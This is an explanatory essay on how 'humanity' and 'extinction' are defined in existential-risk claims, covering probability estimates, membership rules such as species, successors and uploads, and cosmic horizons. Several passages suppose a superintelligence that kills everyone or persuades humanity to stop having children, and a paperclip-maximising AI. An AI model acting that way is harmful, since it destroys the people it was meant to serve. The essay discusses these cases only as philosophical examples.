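# What "humanity" and "extinction" mean in claims about existential risk

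## What a claim about human extinction says

Human extinction is the complete disappearance of humanity. Until the nineteenth century, hardly anyone in the West believed it could happen. The philosopher Émile Torres gives two reasons in an introduction to the ethics of extinction (Torres 2025, in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*). Most people accepted the Great Chain of Being, the idea that nature is a complete series of kinds, none of which could go missing. Most also expected a Christian end of the world, followed by eternal life for believers.

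People now give probabilities for human extinction, as in "there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100". 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* describes a forecasting tournament in which experts on particular dangers gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 1%. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) put a similar question to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 1,800 forecasters had answered by late 2025, and their combined estimate was also 1%.

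Such figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event, and a sentence of this kind has six parts that can differ from one speaker to the next:

- Membership is the rule for which beings count as humanity. A narrow rule admits only the species Homo sapiens, while broader ones also admit some or all of its successors, perhaps including machines.
- Spatial scope is the region from which humans must be absent, which might be the Earth or something far larger.
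- Completeness is how few humans may remain. In Karger's tournament "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten.
- Permanence is whether humans must stay absent or could later return.
- The deadline is the date by which it must happen, here 2100.
- The probability is the 10%.

A probability of extinction needs to be attributed to someone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper that set out the idea of existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes probability to mean the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because those involved could not yet be sure. In this sense, a 10% chance of extinction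 measures how far somebody's evidence supports the prediction. Two forecasters with different evidence can give 1% and 6% without either having reasoned badly.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes premature extinction or a comparably large and lasting loss of humanity's future value. Existential risk is the risk of such an event. People often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, but an existential catastrophe can happen without extinction, and extinction can happen without an existential catastrophe.

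*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of the available definitions by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, gives examples of both. In one, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who ever live afterwards live very badly. Humanity does not go extinct, and its population might never fall, but most of what made the future worth having is lost. Bostrom had earlier included cases of this general sort in a category he called "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into the technologically enhanced civilisation he hoped for.

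The opposite case is an extinction that comes as late as possible. The universe is heading for heat death, a state in which no usable energy remains and nothing can survive. Even if humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, it would still go extinct, but Greaves would not call that a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. The definition therefore includes the word "premature".

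How large must a loss be to count as comparable? Greaves uses extinction itself as the measuring rod. Let V be the value of how things turn out, and let E[V] be its expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Write E[V | C] for the expected value on the supposition that some event C happens, and E[V | X] for the expected value on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

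E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. (She prefers a causal reading of "on the supposition that", so that merely discovering a catastrophe does not count as a second one.) Take a dictatorship with a 1% chance of eventual overthrow, and assume that life under it is worth about as little as no life at all. Its arrival removes roughly 99% of the expected value of the future. It therefore passes the test even though recovery remains possible.

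Greaves acknowledges that the definition works only for someone who thinks premature extinction would be enormously bad. Anyone who doubts that would need a different benchmark. People therefore have to rank futures as better or worse to decide whether an event is an existential catastrophe, but they need only count to decide whether humanity is extinct, once they have settled what to count and where.

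The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance that unaligned artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. Extinction is only one type of existential catastrophe, as Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Ord's figure also covers outcomes in which people survive, so his probability that AI causes extinction within the century is no higher than about 1 in 10 and could be a good deal lower.

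### The minimal definition

Biologists call a species extinct when its last individual has died. Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that, on this usage, humanity would go extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* died, just as the dodo did when the last dodo died. But she also argues that nobody can tell whether humanity has gone extinct without knowing what humanity and extinction are. It helps to define extinction in a way that leaves open what humanity is.

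Torres supplies one and calls it minimal. Human extinction has occurred if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at some time T1 and there are none at some later time T2. A type is a kind of thing and a token is one instance of it, so on the ordinary understanding each living person is a token of humanity. The definition does not mention place. With a region added, it becomes a short formula. Humanity is extinct at time t if

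N(H, D, t) = 0, and N(H, D, s) > 0 for some earlier time s.

Here H is the class of beings that count as humanity under the chosen membership rule, and D is the region of space in question. The times s and t are Torres's T1 and T2, and N(H, D, t) is the number of members of H that exist inside D at time t.

The first condition is absence. The second is earlier presence, since something that never existed cannot go extinct. Both conditions can hold where nobody would speak of human extinction. When the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, the number of humans there fell from two to zero, so this qualifies as an extinction under the formula if D is the Moon. To avoid this, D has to include at least the places where humans live. Some speakers name the region themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Torres quotes, predicted in 2023 that if people build a superhumanly smart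 AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Torres's definition requires only that humans be absent at one later time, so it would hold even if somebody brought them back afterwards. A speaker who means permanent extinction has to add that N(H, D, u) = 0 for every time u after t. Torres includes this condition in a 2023 Salon article, where the term "terminal extinction" means that Homo sapiens dies out and never returns. A forecaster who counts an outcome with a few survivors as extinction can replace "N = 0" with "N < k" for some threshold k, which was 5,000 in Karger's tournament.

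The sample sentence now has a precise form. Humans exist on Earth today, so for any region that includes the Earth the condition of earlier presence already holds and can drop out. What remains is

P( N(H, D, t) = 0 for some time t between now and 2100 ) = 0.10

where P is the speaker's probability. The sentence in ordinary English supplies the 2100 and the 0.10. It leaves H and D to the listener.

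### Wider terms make a stronger claim

The formula yields a rule about how the choice of H and D affects an extinction claim. Take two regions, with D1 inside D2, and two classes of beings, with every member of H1 also a member of H2. Anyone who belongs to H1 and lives in D1 also belongs to H2 and lives in D2. The narrower count therefore cannot exceed the wider one:

N(H1, D1, t) ≤ N(H2, D2, t)

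If a class of beings is absent from a region, it is also absent from every smaller region inside it. If a class of beings has no members, neither does any narrower class it includes. The reverse does not follow, since Mars could be inhabited even if Earth were empty.

If one statement entails another, the first cannot be more probable than the second, because every possible future that makes the first true also makes the second true. Widening either term makes an extinction claim logically stronger, since more has to happen for it to be true, so it can never make the claim more probable. The wider and narrower claims are equally probable only where the widening makes no practical difference, for example because the extra region is certain to be empty.

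Suppose there is a 10% chance that Homo sapiens is gone from the Earth by 2100. This consists of a 3% chance that intelligent machines that count as our successors remain on Earth, a 1% chance that there are no such machines but a colony of people survives on Mars, and a 6% chance that nothing that could count as humanity remains anywhere in the Solar System.

| Who must be absent | From the Earth | From the Solar System |
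|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens | 10% | 9% |
| Homo sapiens and machine successors | 7% | 6% |

All four figures describe the same beliefs about the future, and a headline could call any of them "the chance of human extinction by 2100". The number never rises as you move right or down the table. This rule doesn't determine which of the 9% and 7% claims should have the higher figure, because the 9% claim covers a larger region and the 7% claim covers a wider class. If the Martian colony had been more likely than the machines, the order of these two figures would have been reversed.

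In the Salon article, Torres uses "final extinction" to mean terminal extinction in which the species also leaves no successors to take its place. Final extinction cannot happen without terminal extinction, so it cannot be more likely, and it could be much less likely. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Torres notes that an artificial superintelligence would fit that description. If one killed every person and went on running, our species would be gone, but "humanity" by Bostrom's definition would not be extinct.

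The same logic applies to completeness, permanence and the deadline. The experts in Karger's tournament who gave a 6% probability to a population below 5,000 should give 6% or less to a population of zero, since zero is also below 5,000. Requiring permanence cannot raise the probability, because permanent absence includes absence at any given moment. A later deadline has the opposite effect, since extinction by 2100 is also extinction by 2200. With no deadline, the heat death of the universe makes it almost certain that humanity will go extinct, so the claim is barely informative.

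The rule applies only to probabilities that one person holds on one body of evidence. A pessimist may well give a higher probability to the disappearance of all successors than an optimist gives to that of the species. The rule also holds only if humans once lived in the smaller region. If all humans everywhere died tomorrow, they would be absent from Jupiter, but they would not have gone extinct there. Neither limit matters when a single speaker compares regions that all include the Earth and classes that all include Homo sapiens.

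### Going extinct and being extinct

The word "extinction" covers both the process of going extinct, during which the count falls to zero, and the state of being extinct that follows. Torres compares these to dying and being dead: a person may dread the pain of dying, the nonexistence that follows, or both.

The minimal definition specifies the end state but not how it comes about. In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence kills everyone on Earth over a week. In another, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over 120 years. N(H, D, t) is zero at the end of both, so the formula gives the same result for each. The two scenarios look very different morally, and how different depends on where one thinks the harm lies.

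The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the disagreement by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Torres reports that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all future people from existing. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that there would be 500 trillion future people if humanity lasted another ten million years. On Parfit's view, most of the badness of extinction lies in the state of being extinct. Torres, with some qualifications, places all of it in the process of going extinct, because nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence. Others hold that being extinct would be an improvement, though most of them condemn any violent way of bringing it about.

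All of these people need the same definitions. Someone who objects to the dying has to know whose deaths count, and someone who objects to the emptiness afterwards has to know which beings would prevent it and where they would have to live. Without shared definitions, two people can both say "I oppose human extinction" when one wants to preserve Homo sapiens and the other wants to replace it. Torres considers the statement meaningless until its terms are defined.

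## Who counts as human: the species, its descendants or its abilities

Nobody can apply the formula N(H, D, t) = 0 until they have decided which beings belong to H. Writers on human extinction use at least five membership rules:

- Humanity is every living member of Homo sapiens. Finneron-Burns starts from this rule, which is close to the dictionary definition. EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a reference page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, likewise defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of the species.
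- Humanity is "Earth-originating intelligent life". Bostrom gave this definition in 2013.
- Humanity is all humans, together with any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Ord adopts this rule in his book *The Precipice* (2020).
- Humanity is Homo sapiens and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to a different species or are not biological. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use the word "human" in this way in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021).
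- Humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Finneron-Burns ends up defending this rule.

The narrow definition equates humanity with Homo sapiens. Bostrom, Ord, and Greaves and MacAskill hold versions of the broad definition. Finneron-Burns's rule is stricter than the narrow definition, because a living population of Homo sapiens may not count as humanity under it. Extinction is therefore at least as likely on her rule as on the narrow one. Suppose there is a 6% chance that no Homo sapiens remain in 2100, and a further 2% chance that some remain but have all lost the ability to reason. The chance of human extinction is then 6% on the narrow definition and 8% on hers.

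The three broad definitions also differ from one another. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and it is a moral agent if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent. A machine might be able to follow a moral argument and act on it while feeling nothing. Many philosophers think a being without consciousness has no interests, and so no moral status. On their view, an unconscious superintelligence would not meet Greaves and MacAskill's definition, but it would meet Bostrom's, which requires only intelligence and an origin on Earth.

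Bostrom's wording also covers beings whose only connection to us is a shared planet. If humans died out and raccoons evolved into a technological species ten million years later, the raccoons would be Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future, so the later definition is probably wider than he intended. It is also unclear how intelligent "intelligent life" must be. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) imagines a volcanic winter that kills every human but spares the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do worse than people on IQ tests, but it would be odd to deny that they have any intelligence.

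### Can humans survive without humanity?

Finneron-Burns reaches her definition by arguing that the narrow one counts too many outcomes as survival. She describes situations in which Homo sapiens survives but in which, she thinks, people who worry about extinction would be just as troubled as if the species had died out. If she is right, humanity must be more than the living members of the species.

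Other philosophers already write as if it were. Ord describes human cooperation as having created something greater than the individuals involved. Johann Frick, who has defended the value of humanity's survival, imagines generations that follow one another with no knowledge that earlier ones existed, so that each starts from scratch. He comments that the species survives in this case but that much of what we mean by "humanity" does not. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives each of its trees so long as new ones grow. (She also has a case with only a couple of survivors, which raises the separate question of how few people are too few.)

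In Finneron-Burns's first main case, a virus spreads across the Earth and removes people's ability to reason. They still belong to Homo sapiens, but they can no longer produce art, scientific discoveries or complex language. She suspects that many people would say humanity had not survived. She connects this with a group Parfit described as caring most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress. These people should find the virus no better than extinction, since it ends what they value most.

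However, an outcome can be no better than extinction without being extinction. A library whose pages have all gone blank is as useless as one that has burned down, but it still exists. The virus case shows that the survivors may have lost what made humanity valuable, but it takes a further argument to show that humanity has ended.

Suppose a century after the outbreak, children are born immune and learn to speak, and their grandchildren rebuild the sciences. The natural description is that humanity fell ill and recovered, which implies that it existed throughout. Finneron-Burns could reply that only a permanent loss of reason ends humanity. But then whether humanity existed fifty years after the outbreak would depend on whether anyone recovered fifty years later. On the narrow definition, a complete census in year fifty would settle the matter.

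Finneron-Burns's case of universal misery gives even less support to changing the definition. In this case, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. She suspects most people would again deny that humanity had survived. She also points out an ambiguity in Frick's claim that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends when flourishing does, or it might be what gives humanity its value, so that humanity could continue without flourishing but we would no longer have the same reason to preserve it.

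Finneron-Burns's definition adopts the first reading, but the case fits the second better. The world government is terrible because of what it does to human beings, and a court that later tried its leaders for crimes against humanity would recognize those people as the victims. People have lived through famine and slavery without ceasing to be part of humanity. Finneron-Burns can accept this, because her rule applies to the population as a whole and doesn't exclude individuals who suffer. But it implies that humanity would stop existing if conditions became bad enough for everyone at once, and would exist again when they improved.

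There is also less need to stretch the word "extinction" than the two cases suggest, because a permanent loss of reason or permanent misery would easily qualify as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. Someone can hold that either would be as bad as extinction, or worse, and still say that humanity had survived it.

### Can humanity survive without humans?

If humanity consisted only of abilities and achievements, it could continue after the last human had died. Finneron-Burns tests this idea by imagining a world in which people have uploaded their minds. Bostrom defines uploading as using a computer to reproduce the processing of a particular person's brain, preserving their memories, skills, values and consciousness. Finneron-Burns also considers a version in which we are replaced by conscious artificial intelligence that is cultured, makes scientific discoveries and has emotions.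 These machines may live longer than we do, and they can't feel physical pain because they have no nerves.

This case differs from the other two because the machines have lost none of the abilities on her list. If humanity has ended here, it cannot be because value has disappeared. Finneron-Burns says humanity has ended, and that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans simply going extinct. Bostrom and Ord would say humanity continues.

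She reaches the same verdict on uploads and AI, but the two cases differ. If an upload of Alice is Alice, then uploading everybody ends the species without killing anyone, whereas if machines replace people who then die, everyone has died, whatever the machines go on to achieve. A person could reasonably count the uploads as human and the AI as something else. Much then depends on whether an upload is the original person or a copy, a question about personal identity that none of the five definitions answers.

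Finneron-Burns recognises that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain what makes them special. She appeals to a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". Whether humans or robots write the symphonies makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. In the same essay, Williams imagined benevolent aliens with good reasons for wanting to manage or remove us, and suggested that the question left for a human would be which side to take.

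The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the opposite answer in a 2017 paper, *In Defence of Artificial Replacement*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will probably soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose.
2. These creatures could have significantly better lives than ours.
3. The Earth's resources are limited, so humans would use up some of what the creatures could use.
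4. We have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the cost to ourselves is comparatively small.
5. We should therefore engineer our own extinction and leave the planet to them.

Shiller argues that this outcome would be good but still calls it "extinction", so he is using the narrow definition. He and Williams disagree about the fourth premise. Shiller thinks it doesn't matter which beings make up the future generations, provided their lives go well, while Williams thinks members of a species may care specifically about their own. According to Torres's 2024 Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Google co-founder Larry Page has called that attitude "speciesism". Page meant that his opponent was treating some life forms as inferior merely because they are made of silicon.

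Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes several theorists who think some of our reasons for preventing extinction come from the value of humanity's existence itself, beyond the welfare of future lives. Anyone who takes that position can reject Shiller's conclusion even if the artificial creatures would be happier, but they still need to know what humanity is. Kinship explains why somebody might prefer a future with humans in it, but it does not establish where the boundary of "our own kind" lies, since people can feel kinship with things they have made. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, calls intelligent machines the children of our minds and looks forward to their taking over.

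### Torres's typology

The disagreement is easier to follow with more than one word for extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six types. Two of them are terminal extinction, which is permanent, and final extinction, which is permanent and leaves no successors. Torres's book *Human Extinction* names the other four:

- Demographic extinction happens when the human population falls to zero.
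- Phyletic extinction happens when Homo sapiens evolves into a different species.
- Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.
- Premature extinction happens when humanity dies out too early, for example before it has achieved some important goal.

A single event can fall under several of these headings. If an asteroid kills everyone tomorrow, the extinction is demographic, terminal, final and presumably premature. If people engineer a new posthuman species and the last Homo sapiens later die out, the extinction is terminal but not final. Torres also considers the stock example of an AI that kills everyone because it was told to make as many paperclips as possible. Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor, including this AI, so the extinction is not final. It is normative, because the AI is not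 the kind of successor anyone hoped for.

Whether an extinction is normative depends on which traits one thinks matter. Torres illustrates this with two worlds that look alike. In both, people write poetry, do experiments and go to bars, but in one nobody is conscious. Someone who believes there is no value without consciousness would find that world as worthless as an empty one. If unconscious machines that behaved this way replaced us, that person would call it normative extinction, but someone who cared only about poems and experiments would not.

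Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, reduces Torres's typology to a contrast between phyletic extinction, the end of a species, and normative extinction, the end of the properties we value. He argues that either can happen without the other. Mind uploading would end the species but keep the properties, while in the film *Planet of the Apes*, Homo sapiens survives but loses its humanity. Mantella's definition of normative extinction covers both the film and Finneron-Burns's virus, which Torres's definition would exclude because it requires that humans have successors.

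Mantella also suspects that people in the West would care very little about no longer being Homo sapiens if they could keep their ability to feel, think, speak and judge. That would weaken the appeal to kinship with human bodies, but he cites no survey to support his suspicion.

### Two people who both oppose extinction

Someone who wants to preserve Homo sapiens and someone who wants to replace it can both sign a petition against human extinction, because both would use the term for a world with no intelligent life. But if flourishing posthumans replaced Homo sapiens, only the first person would call that extinction.

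They might even regard each other's ideal as a disaster. Torres quotes Ord's warning that preserving humanity forever as it is now could squander most of its potential. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature may be an existential catastrophe. Ord and Bostrom are prominent longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, and Bostrom is also a transhumanist, who favours using technology to go beyond human biology.

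In the Truthdig article, Torres accuses such thinkers of muddling the public debate. Torres cites a survey in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten "the existence of the human race", and most respondents surely had their own species in mind. Elon Musk has described a battle between "extinctionists" and "humanists" and sees himself as a humanist. Torres disagrees, because Musk's company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI. In Torres's view, Musk and Page both accept that something will replace us and differ mainly about what it should be.

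Bostrom defends the broad definition by arguing that we have no reason to suppose the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us, this need not be a catastrophe, and it might be very desirable. In 2015, Torres used a similar case against the narrow definition. Torres imagined natural selection turning Homo sapiens, over millions of years, into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species named *Gedanken experimentus*. Anyone who equates existential risk with the end of Homo sapiens has to count this as a disaster. Torres called this the Problem of Good Extinction.

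The same article describes a Problem of Bad Extinction for Bostrom's definition. Researchers upload the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload copies itself into a large population that becomes superintelligent. The copies destroy Homo sapiens, colonise space and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and prospered, so by Bostrom's wording humanity is not extinct and has not lost its potential. Yet Bostrom clearly regards the destruction of humanity by hostile machines as an existential catastrophe, and has written a book about how to prevent it.

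In 2015, Torres tentatively proposed defining the relevant group as our current population or any future population that we care about. This gives the desired answer in both cases, but only by making extinction depend on who is speaking. If machines replaced humanity in the way Page hopes, Page could say that no extinction had occurred, Torres could say that one had, and both would be right by this definition. The proposal therefore brings back the ambiguity that makes their apparent agreement misleading.

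Torres is right that the word "extinction" can conceal a serious disagreement, but the charge of deception is weaker. Bostrom, Ord, and Greaves and MacAskill all state their definitions in print, and someone can include successors in "humanity" without wanting Homo sapiens to disappear. Not everyone with these interests uses the broad definition, as the EA Forum page shows. The choice of definition makes no difference for a pandemic or an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves no machines behind. It matters most for AI, because the systems that caused our disappearance could themselves count as part of humanity under the broad definition.

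The narrow definition doesn't fully capture what Torres wants to protect either. In the Truthdig article, a true humanist opposes the replacement or marginalisation of our species within the next few centuries or millennia. That time limit allows for slow evolution over millions of years, which would usually count as extinction under the narrow definition.

### Ancestry or traits

Each broad definition sets one condition on a being's origin and another on its characteristics. Bostrom requires that the being originated on Earth and is intelligent. Ord requires that humans gave rise to it and that it is a moral agent. Greaves and MacAskill require that it descends from us and has moral status comparable to ours.

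A definition of humanity seems to need conditions on both traits and origin. If origin alone were enough, the paperclip-making AI would be part of humanity because humans built it. Any sufficiently intelligent alien would qualify if only traits mattered, so humanity would not be extinct as long as such aliens survived, even if they had no connection to us.

But the requirement that humanity originate on Earth is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's reason for not defining it by species. If what matters is what we have reason to value, a mind's planet of origin seems no more relevant than its species. Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. That explanation would no longer hold if we discovered aliens who also respond to them. A supporter of the broad definition who still excluded those aliens from "humanity" would have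 to say that our own descendants matter to us in a special way. This is close to Williams's point about kinship, which Finneron-Burns uses to exclude the machines.

"Descendant" is a loose term when applied to machines. A child inherits its parents' genes, an upload inherits the organisation of a brain, and an AI inherits only what its designers and training material supply. Greaves and MacAskill allow non-biological descendants, so they must mean more than genetic descent, but their definition does not specify how much inheritance is enough.

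The narrow definition leaves membership to biology. This may not avoid these problems, because biologists and philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a species is, and part of their disagreement is about ancestry and traits.

### Species as individuals and species as kinds

The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in 1974 that a species is an individual, and the philosopher David Hull developed the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). "Individual" here means a particular thing with a beginning, an end and a location in space and time, such as the Roman Empire or your left hand. On this view, an organism is part of its species as a cell is part of a body, and "Homo sapiens" is a proper name for one branch of the tree of life.

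Their main reason is that species evolve. Natural selection can change any trait of a species, and its members vary at any given moment, so no list of traits fits all of them and nothing else. Descent from one generation to the next holds a species together over time. A baby who will never be able to speak or reason is human because she has human parents. For the same reason, an extinct species cannot evolve a second time. In Hull's example, if a creature identical to an extinct pterodactyl evolved today from different ancestors, it would belong to a new species.

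The rival view is that a species is a kind, like gold. An atom is gold if it has 79 protons, wherever it formed. Few biologists now believe that every species has a hidden essence of this sort, because of the variation that Ghiselin and Hull emphasised. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a more flexible version, in which a kind is a cluster of traits that some mechanism, such as interbreeding or a shared pattern of development, tends to keep together, and a member can lack some of those traits.

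The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected to Hull with the example of an all-female lizard species that arose when two other species interbred. Suppose the lizards had died out and the same two species had then interbred again, producing lizards genetically just like the first. Kitcher thought biologists would treat the new lizards as the same species, even though the line of descent had been broken.

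Beings on a distant planet could have our anatomy, genes and mental abilities but have evolved there independently. On Hull's view they would not be Homo sapiens, however close the resemblance, but they would be if species are kinds that depend only on internal traits. On Boyd's version the answer depends on whether common ancestry is one of the things that hold the cluster together, and some of its supporters say that it is. Finneron-Burns remarks that separate groups of humans on different planets would together make up one humanity, but this doesn't settle whether the look-alikes are human.

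Hull's answer fits biological practice better, since biologists now classify organisms mainly by descent. Kitcher's lizards challenge the claim that a species can never restart, but they give little reason to count the look-alikes as human. Both sets of lizards descend from the same parent species, whereas the look-alikes share no ancestors with us. The chance of finding such beings nearby is negligible. They become important if the universe is infinite, because it may then contain duplicates of everyone now alive.

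### How the definitions classify the hard cases

The table below shows whether humanity still exists under each definition. Each row describes the only candidates left after all other humans have gone. The evolved species, the uploads and the AI successors are assumed to be conscious moral agents with at least our moral status. If the AI successors were unconscious paperclip makers, the answer would clearly remain "yes" only under Bostrom's definition.

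Whether gradual evolution ends Homo sapiens depends on how biologists divide up a lineage. Many give the later population a new species name once it has changed enough, and call the disappearance of the earlier species pseudoextinction because its descendants are still alive. Others hold that a species ends only when its lineage splits or dies out, so on their view Homo sapiens could change greatly and remain the same species. A permanent loss of reason raises a different problem for Ord's definition, since he focused on humans because they respond to moral reasons. The survivors would no longer do so, but they would still be humans and so satisfy the definition's wording.

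Four of the five definitions leave it uncertain whether the look-alikes count. Each of the four includes humans or human bodies, so whether the look-alikes qualify depends on whether a species is an individual or a kind, which is disputed. Bostrom's definition avoids this dispute by requiring an origin on Earth.

| Who is left | Homo sapiens only | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves and MacAskill | Finneron-Burns |
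|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An abler species that evolved gradually from us | No, unless an unsplit lineage is one species | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the new bodies count as human |
| Uploads of human minds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI successors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humans who have permanently lost their reason | Yes | Depends on how much intelligence is enough | Yes | Yes | No |
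| Unrelated look-alikes on another planet | Only if species are kinds | No | Only if species are kinds | Only if species are kinds | Only if species are kinds |

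## Where humans must be absent: Earth, the reachable universe or all of space

A membership rule settles which beings to count, but not where to look for them. People who make extinction claims have at least five regions to choose from:

- The Earth is the region in Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth will die.
- The places humans have settled currently amount to the Earth alone, but would include Mars if people lived there permanently.
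- The reachable universe is the region that a signal or ship leaving here now could ever reach.
- The observable universe is the region from which light has had time to reach us.
- All of space includes whatever lies beyond that, and may be infinite.

Each region contains the one before it, so an extinction claim becomes stronger, and can't become more probable, further down the list. If only we and our descendants count as humanity, the choice among the last three makes no difference to claims about this century, because nobody who leaves the Earth today can be more than about 74 light years away by 2100, which is well inside all three. The choice matters over much longer periods, or if beings with no ancestors on Earth also count as humanity.

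### Cosmic horizons

Space is expanding, which carries galaxies apart unless gravity holds them together. A radio signal that leaves Earth today will pass fewer and fewer galaxies every billion years, because the ones ahead keep getting farther away. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the signal will never reach some galaxies.

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which equals 1 today and was smaller in the past. They give a galaxy's position as a comoving distance, which is its actual distance divided by the scale factor. This number stays roughly constant as space expands. In a short time dt, light crosses an actual distance of c dt, where c is the speed of light, but a comoving distance of only c dt / a(t). Adding up these steps from today (t₀) onwards gives the farthest a signal can ever get:

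R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from t₀ to infinity

In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of space eventually doubles distances every 12 billion years, so light leaving Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within a finite distance. Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), calculates that distance as 16.5 billion light years. Cosmologists call this boundary the event horizon, and Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe. The same calculation for light travelling from the Big Bang until today gives the radius of the observable universe, 46.4 billion light years.

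We can therefore see many galaxies that we can never reach. Fewer than 5% of galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that we see the others by light they emitted in the past and will never see them as they are today.

Ord works out several other boundaries from the same two numbers:

| Region around the Earth | Radius (billion light years) | What it contains |
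|---|---|---|
| Return limit | 8.2 | Places from which a traveller at light speed could still come back |
| Reachable universe | 16.5 | Places a signal sent now could reach |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | Places whose light has had time to reach us |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | Places whose light will reach the Earth at some time |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | Places that our descendants could see by travelling |

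People sometimes confuse the event horizon with the Hubble sphere, which has a radius of 14.4 billion light years. Galaxies outside the Hubble sphere are receding from us faster than light, but a signal can still catch up with the nearer ones.

Later work has barely changed these sizes. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin, in *Cosmological horizons* (2025), use newer measurements and get 47.1 billion light years for the observable universe and 63.7 billion for the eventually observable one. The difference between them is the radius of the reachable universe, about 16.6 billion light years. (They ignore the effect of radiation, which mattered only in the very early universe.)

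### The assumption about dark energy

Every radius in the table except that of the observable universe depends on how space will expand in the future. Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration, keeps a constant density forever. Cosmologists express this as w = −1, where w is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If w were between −1 and −1/3, we could still reach only a limited number of galaxies, but if it were greater than −1/3, there would be no limit. If w remained below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart planets and even atoms, and humans would be extinct in every region on the list.

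The evidence that dark energy has a constant density is weaker than it was when Ord wrote. In 2025, a combination of galaxy maps, supernovae and the oldest light in the universe favoured a changing density at 4.2σ. The σ figure measures how far the data depart from what a constant density would predict, and physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery. Lahav and Shah, in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), report that better supernova data have since reduced the figure to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. They convert 3.2σ to odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of a changing density, and conclude with the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven".

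The Dark Energy Survey's full six years of data give a similar 3.0σ when combined with other measurements, according to *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026). Mukherjee and More, in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), find 2.4σ without using the oldest light.

If dark energy is fading, the reachable universe may have no limit. In Lahav and Shah's illustrative model of changing dark energy, matter dominates the universe again in about 6 billion years and the expansion keeps slowing. De Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, in *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025), tested a model in which the acceleration ends even sooner, about a fifth of the universe's present age from now. Their model fits the data about as well as one with constant dark energy density. In it, the integral for R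 is infinite, so a signal sent today would eventually reach any galaxy.

The phrase "reachable universe" could therefore refer to a ball containing about 20 billion galaxies or to an unlimited region, depending on how dark energy behaves over the next hundred billion years. New surveys may soon establish whether dark energy has changed in the past, but that would not prove how it will behave in the future.

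### From "on Earth" to "Earth-originating"

Greaves specifies a region, Earth, while looking for the best way to define existential catastrophe as a type of extinction. Her first candidate is "the extinction of the human species". She adds "premature" because even the luckiest civilisation must end eventually. She then replaces the human species with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" because successors who share our intelligence and capacity for feeling could preserve what makes humans special.

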